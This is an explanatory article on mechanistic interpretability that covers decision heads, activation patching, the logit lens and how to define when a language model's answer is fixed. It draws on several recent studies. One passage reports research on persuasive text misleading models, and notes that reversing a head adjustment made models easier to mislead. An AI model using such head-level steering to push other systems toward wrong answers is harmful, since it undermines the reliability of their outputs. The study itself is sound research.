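# Decision heads in language models: how to find where an answer is fixed

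## How a transformer arrives at an answer, and what a decision head is

Attention heads are small units, many of which run in parallel inside a language model. A decision head is an attention head whose output helps determine which of several possible answers the model gives. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs from its internal computations, have reported such heads in multiple-choice questions, written deductions, spatial puzzles and cases where a misleading passage changes a model's answer from right to wrong. Their results differ on how much of the choice these heads account for.

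The work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A long reply takes many such predictions, but the choice between a few short answers can come down to a single one, which makes multiple-choice questions convenient to study. Take this prompt:

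> Which planet is closest to the Sun?
> (A) Venus
> (B) Mars
> (C) Mercury
> (D) Earth
> Answer: (

The next token should be C. The prompt ends with an open bracket so that the model puts its probability on the bare letter instead of spreading it over near-duplicates, such as the letter with a space in front. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ended their prompts this way in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, which studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. The last token before the answer, here the bracket, is the answer position. Anything the model computes about planets must reach this position in some form to affect the answer, because the model makes its prediction here.

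A model may identify Mercury as the closest and still fail to connect it with the letter C. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with four options, Lieberum and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% by letter, barely above guessing, and 32% by the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

### The residual stream and the margin

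At every token position the model keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token) and then passes through the layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network, and each of these components adds its output to the stream:

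$$r_i^{(\ell)} = r_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of head $h$ in that layer, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP, whose input is the stream after the heads have added their outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with no processing of its own. Components can't overwrite the stream, so removing an earlier contribution means adding its negative. The paper reports hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

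Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so its final state at the answer position is the sum of the bracket's embedding, 5,120 head outputs and 80 MLP outputs. Heads within a layer work independently, but a head in layer 30 takes its input from everything that layers 1 to 29 have added. The sum does not show these dependencies between layers.

To get a prediction, the model rescales the final vector and takes its dot product with a learned vector $w_c$ for each token $c$ in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, a raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

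$$z_c = \frac{1}{s}\, w_c \cdot r_T^{(L)}, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $T$ is the answer position, $L$ the last layer and $s$ the scaling factor. Suppose the planet prompt gives logits of 7 for C, 5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for D. If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, C gets about 86% of the probability and A about 12%.

A single logit means little by itself, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits, called the margin, shows which answer is more likely and by how much. The margin of C over A is $z_C - z_A$, which is 2 here. It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities because the softmax denominators cancel. A margin of 2 makes C about 7.4 times as likely as A, a margin of zero means they are equally likely, and a negative margin means A is more likely. *Towards Best Practices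 of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure for experiments on model internals, partly because it can also reveal components that lower the answer's margin.

The final state is a sum, so for a fixed $s$ the margin is too. Each head and MLP adds a share equal to $(w_C - w_A)$ times its output, divided by $s$. The largest share doesn't necessarily identify the head that determined the answer, because that head may only pass on a result from earlier layers. A head with almost no share of its own may also have influenced the heads with larger shares.

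### Inside an attention head

MLPs work on one position at a time, and only attention heads carry information between positions. In the planet prompt, the word "Mercury" and its label both come before the answer position, so at least one head has to carry the information that identifies the third option to that position. This is a good reason to look for the choice among the heads, though the MLPs at the answer position can still change the information after it arrives.

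Elhage and colleagues showed that the computation of a head splits into two parts. Leaving out normalisation and position encoding,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, r_j$$

The first formula is the query-key part. It compares the vector at the current position $i$ (the query side) with the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ (the key side), and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention, and they determine how much each position contributes to the head's output. The second formula is the output-value part, which determines the content of that output. The matrix $W_{OV}$ transforms the vector at each position, and the head adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream at position $i$.

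Suppose a head at the answer position puts 0.85 of its attention on the label C and spreads the remaining 0.15 over other tokens. Its output is then mostly $W_{OV}$ applied to the vector at C. If $W_{OV}$ maps a letter's vector to a direction that raises the logit of the same letter, the head copies C into the answer. If Mercury is then moved to option A, the same head gives the right answer as long as its attention moves to A, without any change to $W_{OV}$. The attention weights determine which letter is copied, and they depend on the query and keys, which earlier layers shaped. A head can therefore control the answer even when earlier layers computed it.

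A head could also affect the answer without its attention ever moving. It might always attend to the end of the question, where earlier layers have left an answer, and pass that answer on. This head can look like one whose attention moves, because in both cases the head's output varies with the letter the model gives.

### Swapping one component's output

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a component affects the model's answer. It requires two prompts with different correct answers. For the planet question, swapping Venus and Mercury makes A the correct answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the remaining steps as follows.

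1. Run the model on the first prompt (right answer C) and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the second prompt (right answer A) and record the margin of C over A, which should be negative.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the output of one head at the answer position with its saved output from the first prompt. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. Compare the new margin with the old one, and repeat for the next head.

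Say the margin of C over A is +4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second, and the swap brings it to −1. A common way to put the result on a fixed scale is

$$E = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{second}}}{M_{\text{first}} - M_{\text{second}}}$$

which comes to 3/8 here. Zero means that the swap did nothing, and one means that this head alone carried the whole difference across. At 3/8 the model still answers A. The head has moved the margin a good way without changing the choice. Not all studies report margins: Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, measure how much probability the correct option regains.

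The method swaps a head's output instead of deleting the head because deletion disturbs everything the head does, including work unrelated to the choice. Both planet prompts have the same question and format, so a head that only detects that the answer should be one of four letters should have nearly the same output in both, and swapping it should change nothing. But the swap can miss heads that the model depends on. A head that links "closest to the Sun" with Mercury may behave identically in the two prompts and score zero. Keeping the options fixed and changing the question to the third planet from the Sun would reveal that head. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a positive result concerns the difference between the two prompts, and that it holds for the kind of prompt the researcher tested.

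### What the label covers

A decision head is an attention head whose output at the answer position causally affects which candidate the model chooses. This definition excludes heads whose output predicts the answer but can be swapped without changing anything, and heads that act at earlier positions, such as the tokens of the options. It also excludes heads that raise all four letters equally above the rest of the vocabulary, because they affect the format of the reply but not the margin between the letters.

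The definition sets no minimum for how much a head must shift the margin. Most heads probably shift it by a tiny amount, so a cutoff is needed, and different papers use different cutoffs. They also use "decision head" and similar names for rather different things.

The earliest related head is the "correct letter" head, which Lieberum and colleagues described in Chinchilla in 2023. It attends from the answer position to the label of the correct option and copies that letter to the output.

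A year later, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) used "decision-making" in a different sense in *How to think step-by-step*. They gave Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, short deductions about invented creatures (lempuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are bright, Max is a lempus; is Max bright?) and had it write out its reasoning. They called a step decision-making if the model had to choose which statement to use next, for example whether to begin with Max or with the lempuses. To score a head for these steps, they knocked out all heads at the last token, restored that one, and measured how far the probability of the correct next token recovered. Many of the heads they found also mattered for copying and for inference, so they did not form a separate group. The set picked out for inference could support all ten steps of the deduction, with fewer heads than either of the other sets. A different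 set of heads, all from the 16th block on (about halfway through the network), wrote the answer token for each step. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses "reasoning decision heads" for heads that match the conditions of a rule or select a premise.

Two other 2026 papers use the term for heads involved in choosing the answer itself. Sun and colleagues studied how persuasive text misleads a model and found "decision heads" that attend mainly to the end of an option's text, whereas a correct letter head attends to the option's label. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) studied spatial reasoning. They described in words a viewer who turns left or right several times and sees an object after each turn, then asked the model what is in view after the last turn. To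 make their pairs, they reversed the last turn and discarded cases where the answer stayed the same. They then swapped one head at a time while holding the other heads fixed, a variant called path patching. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that here received only text, few heads had a sizeable effect, most of them in layers 21 to 28. Removing the strongest ones cut accuracy sharply, while removing random heads left it stable.

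Yang and colleagues named the heads afterwards, based on their attention patterns. They called head 22.1 (layer 22, head 1) a "proposal head" because it attends to all the candidate objects. They gave the name "answer decision heads" to heads 23.11 and 26.14, which attend narrowly to the object the model goes on to output. This is weaker evidence than the name suggests. The interventions show that the strongest heads matter as a group, but the idea that these two pick the object is an interpretation of where they attend. Head 27.14, one layer later, attends strongly to the word "unknown", and removing it lowered the share of "unknown" answers from 65.78% to 40.73%. Evidently, the answer was still open in many cases after heads 23.11 and 26.14.

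The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists about forty named types of head, many of them named after the task in which they were first noticed. Different names may refer to the same head, and "decision head" refers to several kinds.

### A few heads or many

Researchers have not settled whether a small set of heads selects the answer or many components each contribute a little. Sun and colleagues report that one or a few heads account for most of the effect of persuasion in each of four models, whereas *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that intervening on the heads whose outputs best predict the model's preference does not consistently have a larger effect than intervening on random heads. The tasks, models and methods differ, so both findings may be correct for the cases they cover.

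A good deal depends on the answer in practice. If the choice passes through one or two heads, an engineer could watch where those heads attend and notice when a planted passage captures them. Sun and colleagues raise this kind of detection as a prospect. Correction they tried: a small trained adjustment to one or two heads per model raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved at least 95% of the decisions that had been correct without persuasion. The same training on random heads in the same layers had a negligible effect. (Reversing the sign of the adjustment made the models much easier to mislead, so whoever can reach such a head can use it in either direction.)

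Yang and colleagues retrained only the 32 strongest heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which raised its accuracy on their puzzles from 48.7% to 78.7% and left its MMLU score unchanged. Retraining the whole model raised puzzle accuracy further, to 96.3%, but lowered the MMLU score by 4.7 points.

If many components share the choice of answer, monitoring a handful of heads misses most of the process, and correcting those heads may be too weak an intervention to change the answer. Dutta and colleagues found several routes to the same answer running in parallel. They concluded that anyone trying to change how a model reasons by strengthening or weakening some pathways has to account for all the parallel routes.

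## Defining commitment before looking for it

Before asking whether a few heads or many fix an answer, a researcher has to define "fixed." The literature uses "commitment" in two main senses. Commitment in depth is the layer after which the leading answer stays the same for the rest of a single forward pass, the run through all the layers that produces one token. Commitment in time is the token after which the model's preferred answer stays the same for the rest of the text it generates.

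In the planet prompt, the answer is the next token, so the only question is at which layer it is fixed. If the model first writes a paragraph about planets, each token takes its own pass through all the layers, and the model's preferred answer can change from one token to the next. A head that matters in the last pass, which produces the answer letter, may have had no effect in earlier passes.

### An answer can be readable before it is settled

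Many studies look for the answer with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden state. A probe that predicts the final answer well does not prove that the answer is already fixed, though it can easily be mistaken for proof.

Suppose a model is asked whether a + b is greater than c + d, and the probe reads the model's state just after the question. If that state represents the four numbers along separate directions, a linear probe can add the first two, subtract the other two and check the sign. It will then predict the answer of any model that does such sums correctly, even if the model has not added anything yet and its output at that point still favours the wrong answer.

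Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an even starker example, in which the answer never reaches the output at all. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the hidden state equal Z, and let the logits for the two classes be 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is then −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model outputs class 0 every time. It is wrong whenever Z is 1, and a probe on the hidden state is right in every one of those cases. (The logits still contain the label too, since −1 and −2 tell the two cases apart. The information survives to the end without affecting the choice.)

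A probe can also pick up a name that the model is about to write for some other reason. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using a synthetic task in which Qwen3.5-4B weighs several named candidates before answering. They took 353 correct answers in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, and read the hidden state one token before that first wrong name. One probe predicted the name about to appear with 97% accuracy, compared with 23% for guessing. A second probe, trained on the same states to predict the final answer, reached only 22%, compared with 19% for guessing. Accuracy for the final answer rose to 86% only at the token just before the model wrote it in its conclusion.

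The order reversed on MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B, where Han and colleagues found the final answer much easier to read than the next option mentioned. Their probe could read the final answer to some extent even before the model had referred to any option. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so it is unclear which of them caused the reversal.

Forced answering, which cuts the reasoning off partway and makes the model answer at once, is one way to get closer to the model's own preference. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used it alongside probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On MMLU, both methods predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The agreement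 between the two methods makes the early answers on MMLU more credible, because a forced answer comes from the model's own output. However, a forced answer only describes the moment when the reasoning is cut off, and the preference may change afterwards.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found such changes in long addition. Olmo-3-7B models from three training stages could often give the correct sum straight after the prompt, but their accuracy fell sharply once the written working began and recovered only near its end. Halfway through the working, at most 18.8% of cases had reached a point from which every later forced answer was correct. The interruption may cause part of the fall, since a model that has just written one digit of a column may give that digit when asked for the total. Even so, the models could often give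 the correct answer before it was fixed.

### Correctness and confidence

Dalton's definition of commitment requires the answer to be correct from some point on, so a model that settles on a wrong sum and keeps it counts as uncommitted. That suits a study of arithmetic, but it is the wrong definition for finding decision heads, because a model can also commit to a wrong answer, and the cases where persuasion misleads a model are among the most interesting.

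Confidence describes a single moment, so a model can put 92% on one answer and favour the other a token later. A model's stated confidence is a different measure. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, then let them either show the answer to a user or abstain. In nearly every combination of model and benchmark, stated confidence was a better predictor of that choice than of whether the answer was right. Confidence calculated from the answer's token probabilities mostly predicted both about equally well. Kumaran uses "commitment" to mean standing behind an answer already given, which doesn't depend on how early or late a model commits in the sense used here.

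### Measuring the preference at every token

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* avoids probes in its definition and uses the probabilities that the model itself assigns to each possible answer. Let $\xi$ be the model's state after some text, and let $y$ be a phrase of $T$ tokens that could come next, such as "Verdict: yes". The score of the phrase is its log-probability:

$$S(y \mid \xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \xi, y_{<t})$$

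An answer may have several acceptable wordings. If $V(a)$ is the set of wordings for answer $a$, the finite-answer score adds up their probabilities:

$$S(a \mid \xi) = \log \sum_{y \in V(a)} e^{S(y \mid \xi)}$$

For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the two scores is

$$\delta(\xi) = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi)$$

and the probability of "yes", counting only the two answers, is $1/(1+e^{-\delta})$. Delta works like a margin of yes over no, and is exactly that if each answer has just one wording of one token. The longer phrases make it possible to compute delta in the middle of a text, where neither "yes" nor "no" would be a natural next word.

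One drawback is that delta can be large even when both verdicts are very unlikely continuations, as they are halfway through a calculation, when the model is about to write a digit. If "Verdict: yes" has a probability of one in a million and "Verdict: no" one in ten million, delta is 2.3, and the yes-or-no distribution gives yes about 91%. The measure shows which answer the model would favour if it had to write one of those phrases now. This may or may not amount to a preference in any richer sense, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

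The other definitions follow from delta. Answer onset, $\tau_{\text{onset}}$, is the first token at which a parser (here a simple text-matching rule) can extract the answer. Let $a^*$ be that answer and $a_t$ the one that delta favours at token $t$. For a threshold $\gamma$, commitment time is

$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : a_t = a^*,\ |\delta_t| \ge \gamma,\ a_s = a^* \text{ for all } t \le s < \tau_{\text{onset}}\}$$

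The commitment time, $\tau_{\text{commit}}$, is the first token at which the eventual answer leads by at least $\gamma$ and after which it never loses the lead. The lead time, or lead, is $\tau_{\text{onset}} - \tau_{\text{commit}}$, the number of tokens between commitment and the visible answer. The main experiments use $\gamma = 2$, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%.

Suppose a model writes "yes" at token 8, after these values:

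| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.6 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Probability of yes | 65% | 92% | 43% | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

"Yes" leads from token 4 onward, but delta is only 1.1 there, which is below the threshold. Commitment comes at token 5, where delta is 3. Delta has to clear the threshold only once, so if it had dropped to 0.5 at token 6, commitment would still be at token 5.

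This definition can't be applied during generation because it depends on what happens later. A rule that stops at the first delta above 2 stops at token 2, just before the preference reverses. The rule gives the right final answer here because the reversal is temporary, but nothing at token 2 distinguishes this text from one in which the reversal lasts.

### Why a greedy continuation proves nothing

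Under greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable next token. Stopping it partway and letting it continue therefore always leads to the original answer, so this test can't show where the answer was fixed. The next token depends only on the text so far. Restarted at token 3 of the example, the model writes the same tokens 4 and 5 as before and ends with "yes" at token 8.

The same happens from every other starting point, so the test would put commitment at the beginning of the text, although delta favoured "no" at token 3. A model that committed at the last possible moment would produce the same result. Delta avoids this problem because it compares both answers from the same state, including the one that the greedy path never reaches. Forced answering also avoids it, because the inserted request takes the model off its original path.

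### Results on Qwen3-4B-Instruct

The experiments used questions with four numbers and a fixed five-line reply. In the basic version, the question was whether a + b + c + d is even. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, whether the total was even or odd, and finally a verdict of yes or no. One variant changed the wording of the prompt and the line labels, and another replaced yes and no with "affirmative" and "negative". In the last variant, the question was whether a + b is greater than c + d. All the texts came from greedy decoding.

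| Task | Samples | Task accuracy | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead | Median lead | Online rule matches final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 | 10 | 52.1% |
| Parity, reworded | 96 | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 | 10 | 52.1% |
| Parity, affirmative/negative | 96 | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 | 9 | 51.0% |
| Comparison of sums | 64 | 84.4% | 36.6 | 31.1 | 36 if correct, 14 if wrong | 95.3% |

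The mean leads run from 17 to 31 tokens. The definition only covers commitment before onset, so every lead is at least one token and only the size of the leads is informative. For the parity tasks, the medians of 9 or 10 tokens describe a typical text better than the means, because some very long leads raise the means.

The template also reveals the answer before the parser detects it, because the fourth line states whether the total is even or odd, but the parser reads the verdict only from the fifth. The last few tokens of the lead therefore come after a human reader can tell the answer. In a second run with stricter formatting, the mean leads on the parity tasks shrank to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens. If that run kept the even-or-odd line, there may have been little or no commitment before a reader could tell the answer. The comparison task kept a longer mean lead of 13.7 tokens.

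Commitment did not depend on the answer being correct. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of those it had committed to its wrong answer before the verdict, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens. In these texts, the preferred answer switched 5.5 times on average before the verdict, compared with 0.7 times when the model was correct. In the other two wrong cases, it switched nine times on average and never reached the threshold without switching again later.

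The last column of the table comes from a rule that uses only current and past values. It stops when delta is at least 2 in either direction and the last three available values favour the same answer. In the worked example, a rule that required three values would not have stopped until token 6. The tested rule evidently needed fewer, because on average it stopped less than one token into the reply. On the parity tasks, its prediction at that point matched the model's final answer about half the time, which is chance level.

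Before it had worked anything out, the model typically favoured one verdict over the other by 88% to 12% or more, and this preference did not predict what it eventually wrote. The comparison task was different, probably because a rough impression of the numbers is enough to tell which sum is larger, while parity depends on the last digit of every number. For correct comparisons, the median lead of 36 tokens covers almost the whole reply.

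The failure is specific to this rule. In the stricter run, the researchers chose thresholds on some of the texts and tested them on the others, and also required the rule to wait until a set portion of the reply had passed. The predictions then matched the final answer in 89.5% to 100% of cases, though each task had only 19 to 29 test texts. Waiting is easy with a fixed template because every reply has nearly the same length, which isn't true of open-ended reasoning.

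All of this describes how the preference develops but doesn't show what produces it. When the researchers shifted delta directly by editing the residual stream, the written answers did not flip.

### The matching definition in depth

For a single forward pass, layers take the place of tokens. The logit lens makes the comparison possible: it applies the model's final normalisation and output vectors to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as though that layer were the last. Let $a_\ell$ be the candidate with the highest logit after layer $\ell$, and $L$ the last layer. Commitment in depth is then

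$$\ell_{\text{commit}} = \min\{\ell : a_{\ell'} = a_L \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}$$

A researcher can add a threshold on the margin here too. The requirement about later layers serves the same purpose as the ban on later reversals in time. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. A lead at one layer therefore does not count as a commitment, just as a delta of 2.4 at token 2 does not.

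*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) uses the same kind of definition for the top token in the entire vocabulary, and calls the layer the "saturation layer". If the model's final top token is one of the candidates, comparing only the candidates puts commitment at the same layer or an earlier one. For example, C may lead the other three letters from layer 25 on, while an unrelated word outranks all four until layer 30.

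*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) instead defines the decisive layer as the one where the eventual answer's average rank among the options improves most. This steepest change and the last change can be far apart. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct they nearly coincide. On QASC, a set of science questions, the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.04 right after the steepest change, so it was already in first place almost every time. In Llama-3.1-8B the average rank was 1.42, and accuracy rose from 59% at that layer to 74% at the end, so many answers were evidently not yet fixed there. Averaging also hides differences between questions, whereas the last-change definition gives each question its own layer.

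### Choices that move the result

The researcher first has to define the set of possible answers, because a preference can only be stable relative to the alternatives being compared. In the viewpoint puzzles of Yang and colleagues, the model often answered "unknown". A measure that compared only the objects might show one object consistently ahead even when the model went on to answer "unknown". With more than two candidates, delta is not enough, and the researcher has to decide whether commitment means that the same answer stays on top, that it leads the runner-up by some margin, or that the whole distribution has narrowed. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* does not test these cases.

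Wording affects the score even when the candidate answers stay the same. The score adds up log-probabilities over every token of a phrase, so a longer or rarer wording tends to score lower. In the stricter run, the researchers scored both the bare answer words and the full verdict phrases. The two sets of deltas correlated almost perfectly, yet on the reworded parity task they favoured different answers at 11% of the positions. Option labels can also shift more of the choice to later layers. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal labelled the options with roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 fell from 70% to 57%, although its final accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 77%.

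A higher threshold delays commitment. In the worked example, commitment moves from token 5 to token 6 at $\gamma = 3$ and disappears at $\gamma = 5$. The measured leads were less sensitive to the threshold. With $\gamma = 8$, the mean lead on the basic parity task was still 13.7 tokens, down from 17.4, though it fell from 31.1 to 20.8 on the comparison task.

When a researcher tests commitment by swapping activations between two prompts, the result also depends on the contrast prompt. In the planet example, exchanging two options changes only the correct letter, while asking for the third planet changes the correct planet too. If a model settles on Mercury at layer 20 and on the letter C only at layer 25, exchanging the options could reveal only the later step.

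## Finding the layers where the answer is fixed

A researcher can find the layers where the answer is fixed by swapping the whole residual stream at the answer position between two prompts, one layer at a time, and seeing where the answer changes. This test can't identify individual heads, but it narrows the search for them. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the researcher can rule out most of the 1,024 heads if the choice depends on only two or three layers.

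This step also uses activation patching, but on the whole residual stream instead of one head. For the planet question, the researcher takes the version whose correct answer is C and the version whose correct answer is A, and keeps the question only if the model gets both right. The researcher then replaces the state at the answer position in the A version with the saved state from the C version, after layer 1 in one run, after layer 2 in the next, and so on. The researcher plots the margin of C over A for each layer and looks for the layer where the swap starts to make the model answer C.

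Both ends of the resulting curve are predictable. Swapping the state at the answer position after layer 1 leaves the answer at A, because that state contains little about which option is correct and later heads gather that information from the tokens of the A version. After the last layer, the swap always produces C, because the model computes its logits from this vector alone. Every model therefore switches somewhere, and only the position and steepness of the switch are informative. A jump within one layer suggests that most of the relevant information arrives there. A gradual rise in the average may mean that many layers contribute, or that each question switches abruptly at its own layer. Plotting a separate curve for each question distinguishes the two cases.

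The swap leaves the A version's options in place, so heads in later layers can still attend to them. If the model answers C anyway, those layers have not changed the answer back to A.

Swapping only one layer's attention output produces a peak across layers instead of a step. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, ran both tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model had to complete sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning" with "able" or "unable", and one kind of paired sentence had "so" in place of "yet". Swapping the whole state at the last token changed the answer from around layer 15 of 32 onward. Swapping single attention outputs at the same token had an effect in the later middle layers, but not in the layers above them.

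### Three models on multiple-choice questions

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, combined layer-by-layer patching with the logit lens. They studied Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text) and a colour-copying task of their own. A typical colour item reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and lists four colours. The prompt states the colour, so the model only has to find the matching letter. All the models could name the colour when there were no options, so their errors on the lettered version came from the format.

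The researchers first checked that the models could handle the format. They wrote each question in 12 versions, putting the correct answer in each of the four positions under each of three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4). A model that always picks the same label scores 25% on this test, regardless of how often that label is correct in the original dataset. For patching, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions of a pair.

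For the second curve, they applied the logit lens to the state at the answer position after each layer:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U \,\operatorname{norm}\left(r_T^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $W_U$ contains the output vectors $w_c$ of all tokens, and norm is the model's final rescaling.

For Olmo, the patching and lens curves differ. On the colour task, swapping the state after any layer before 24 left the predicted letter unchanged, and from layer 24 on the model gave the other prompt's answer. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, with small effects at layers 22 and 23. In the lens, the largest increases in the predicted letter's logit and probability came from layers 26 and 29. Llama and Qwen showed a similar pattern, although their key layers differed from Olmo's. Within each model, the key layers were much the same across datasets, even though accuracy varied a lot. This suggests that patching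 located the step that produces the letter, whatever knowledge the question required.

### Why patching finds the answer before the lens

The lens measures a state only along the output vectors of tokens. If the state represents the choice in another direction, the lens does not detect it until a later layer converts it to the direction of those vectors. Patching copies the entire state, so it transfers the choice however the state represents it.

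Suppose that, after layer 24, the states for the two planet prompts are $b + u$ when the answer is C and $b - u$ when it is A. Let the shared part $b$ favour neither letter, and let $u$ be at right angles to $w_C - w_A$. The lens then gives a margin of

$$\frac{1}{s}\,(w_C - w_A)\cdot(b \pm u) = 0$$

for both prompts. Layer 26 now detects $u$ and adds $k(w_C - w_A)$ to the stream if its sign is positive, or subtracts the same vector if it is negative. Only at this point does the lens show a winner. But swapping the states after layer 24 replaces $-u$ with $+u$, layer 26 does the rest, and the model answers C. Patching puts the switch at layer 24 and the lens puts it at layer 26.

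Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that in Olmo, information in a state may need a couple of layers of processing before it raises the scores of the right tokens. They conclude that a negative result from the lens in an early layer is uninformative. *PatchLens* adds that information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

The lens can also make the opposite error and show a lead that doesn't last. At layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it showed a fairly strong preference for A, whichever letter the model eventually gave. Wiegreffe and colleagues suspect this is because A occurs more often in text. From layer 22 on, the curves for the four letters were similar.

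Two refinements try to translate earlier states before projecting them. According to *MicroLens* (2026), the tuned lens learns a separate linear map (plus a constant) for each layer, while the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final state. *Silent Dissent* (2026) gives the Jacobian version as

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U \,\operatorname{norm}\left(J_\ell\, r_T^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r^{(L)}}{\partial r^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

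with the average taken over general text. In the example above, $J_{24}$ would turn $u$ towards $w_C - w_A$ if layer 26 made the same conversion in ordinary text. If it did so only in multiple-choice prompts, the average would mostly miss it. Either lens may reveal the answer earlier than the plain one does, but neither changes anything in the model, so a researcher still needs patching to show that the answer depends on the state.

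### Selection and amplification

The gap between layer 24 and layers 26 and 29 suggests two processes. Selection determines which answer leads, and amplification then raises that answer's logit. In a patching experiment, selection is complete at the first layer from which the swapped state determines the letter. Later layers that increase that letter's lead are amplifying it.

In Olmo, the amplification came from the attention outputs of layers 26, 27 and 29, which widened the gap between the winning letter and its closest rival. The MLP outputs raised the logits of all four letters by similar amounts, which favoured letters over other words but did not change the choice between them. Layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens by the same amount, so it had no effect on the probabilities. When the researchers swapped attention outputs between prompts, the main effect was again at layer 24 and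 came from a single head.

A model can select the correct letter without amplifying its lead over the others much. Olmo's base model learned the colour task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when its accuracy rose from near chance to near 100%. At that stage it ranked the letters correctly but by small margins, which kept growing as training continued to about 652,000 steps. Worked examples in the prompt had a comparable effect on Olmo 7B Instruct. With three examples, the model gave nearly all the probability to the letter it predicted. Without examples it did not, although its accuracy was similar.

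Searching only for large increases in the answer's logit can turn up the layers that amplify the answer instead of the layers that select it. Removing an amplifying layer may make the model less confident without changing its answer. If the selection is changed instead, the model gives a different letter, which the later layers amplify just as strongly.

### Labels that the model does not expect

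The division between the two processes depends on the labels. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the lens showed that Olmo first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not labels in the prompt. It then switched abruptly to the correct label at layer 29. Qwen made the same switch at layer 23 of 28, and both models did the same with the labels O, E, B and P. Wiegreffe and colleagues do not report this behavior for Llama.

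The patching results matched the lens results here. When the researchers inserted states from a Q/Z/R/X prompt into an A/B/C/D prompt, Olmo decisively favoured the new label only from layer 29. In a prompt with the labels 1 to 4, the lens never showed A to D as serious candidates, yet patching between lettered and numbered versions also pointed to layer 29. The correct option stayed in the same place in these pairs and only its label changed. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore suggest that layer 24 may determine the position of the correct option, and layer 29 the token that labels that position.

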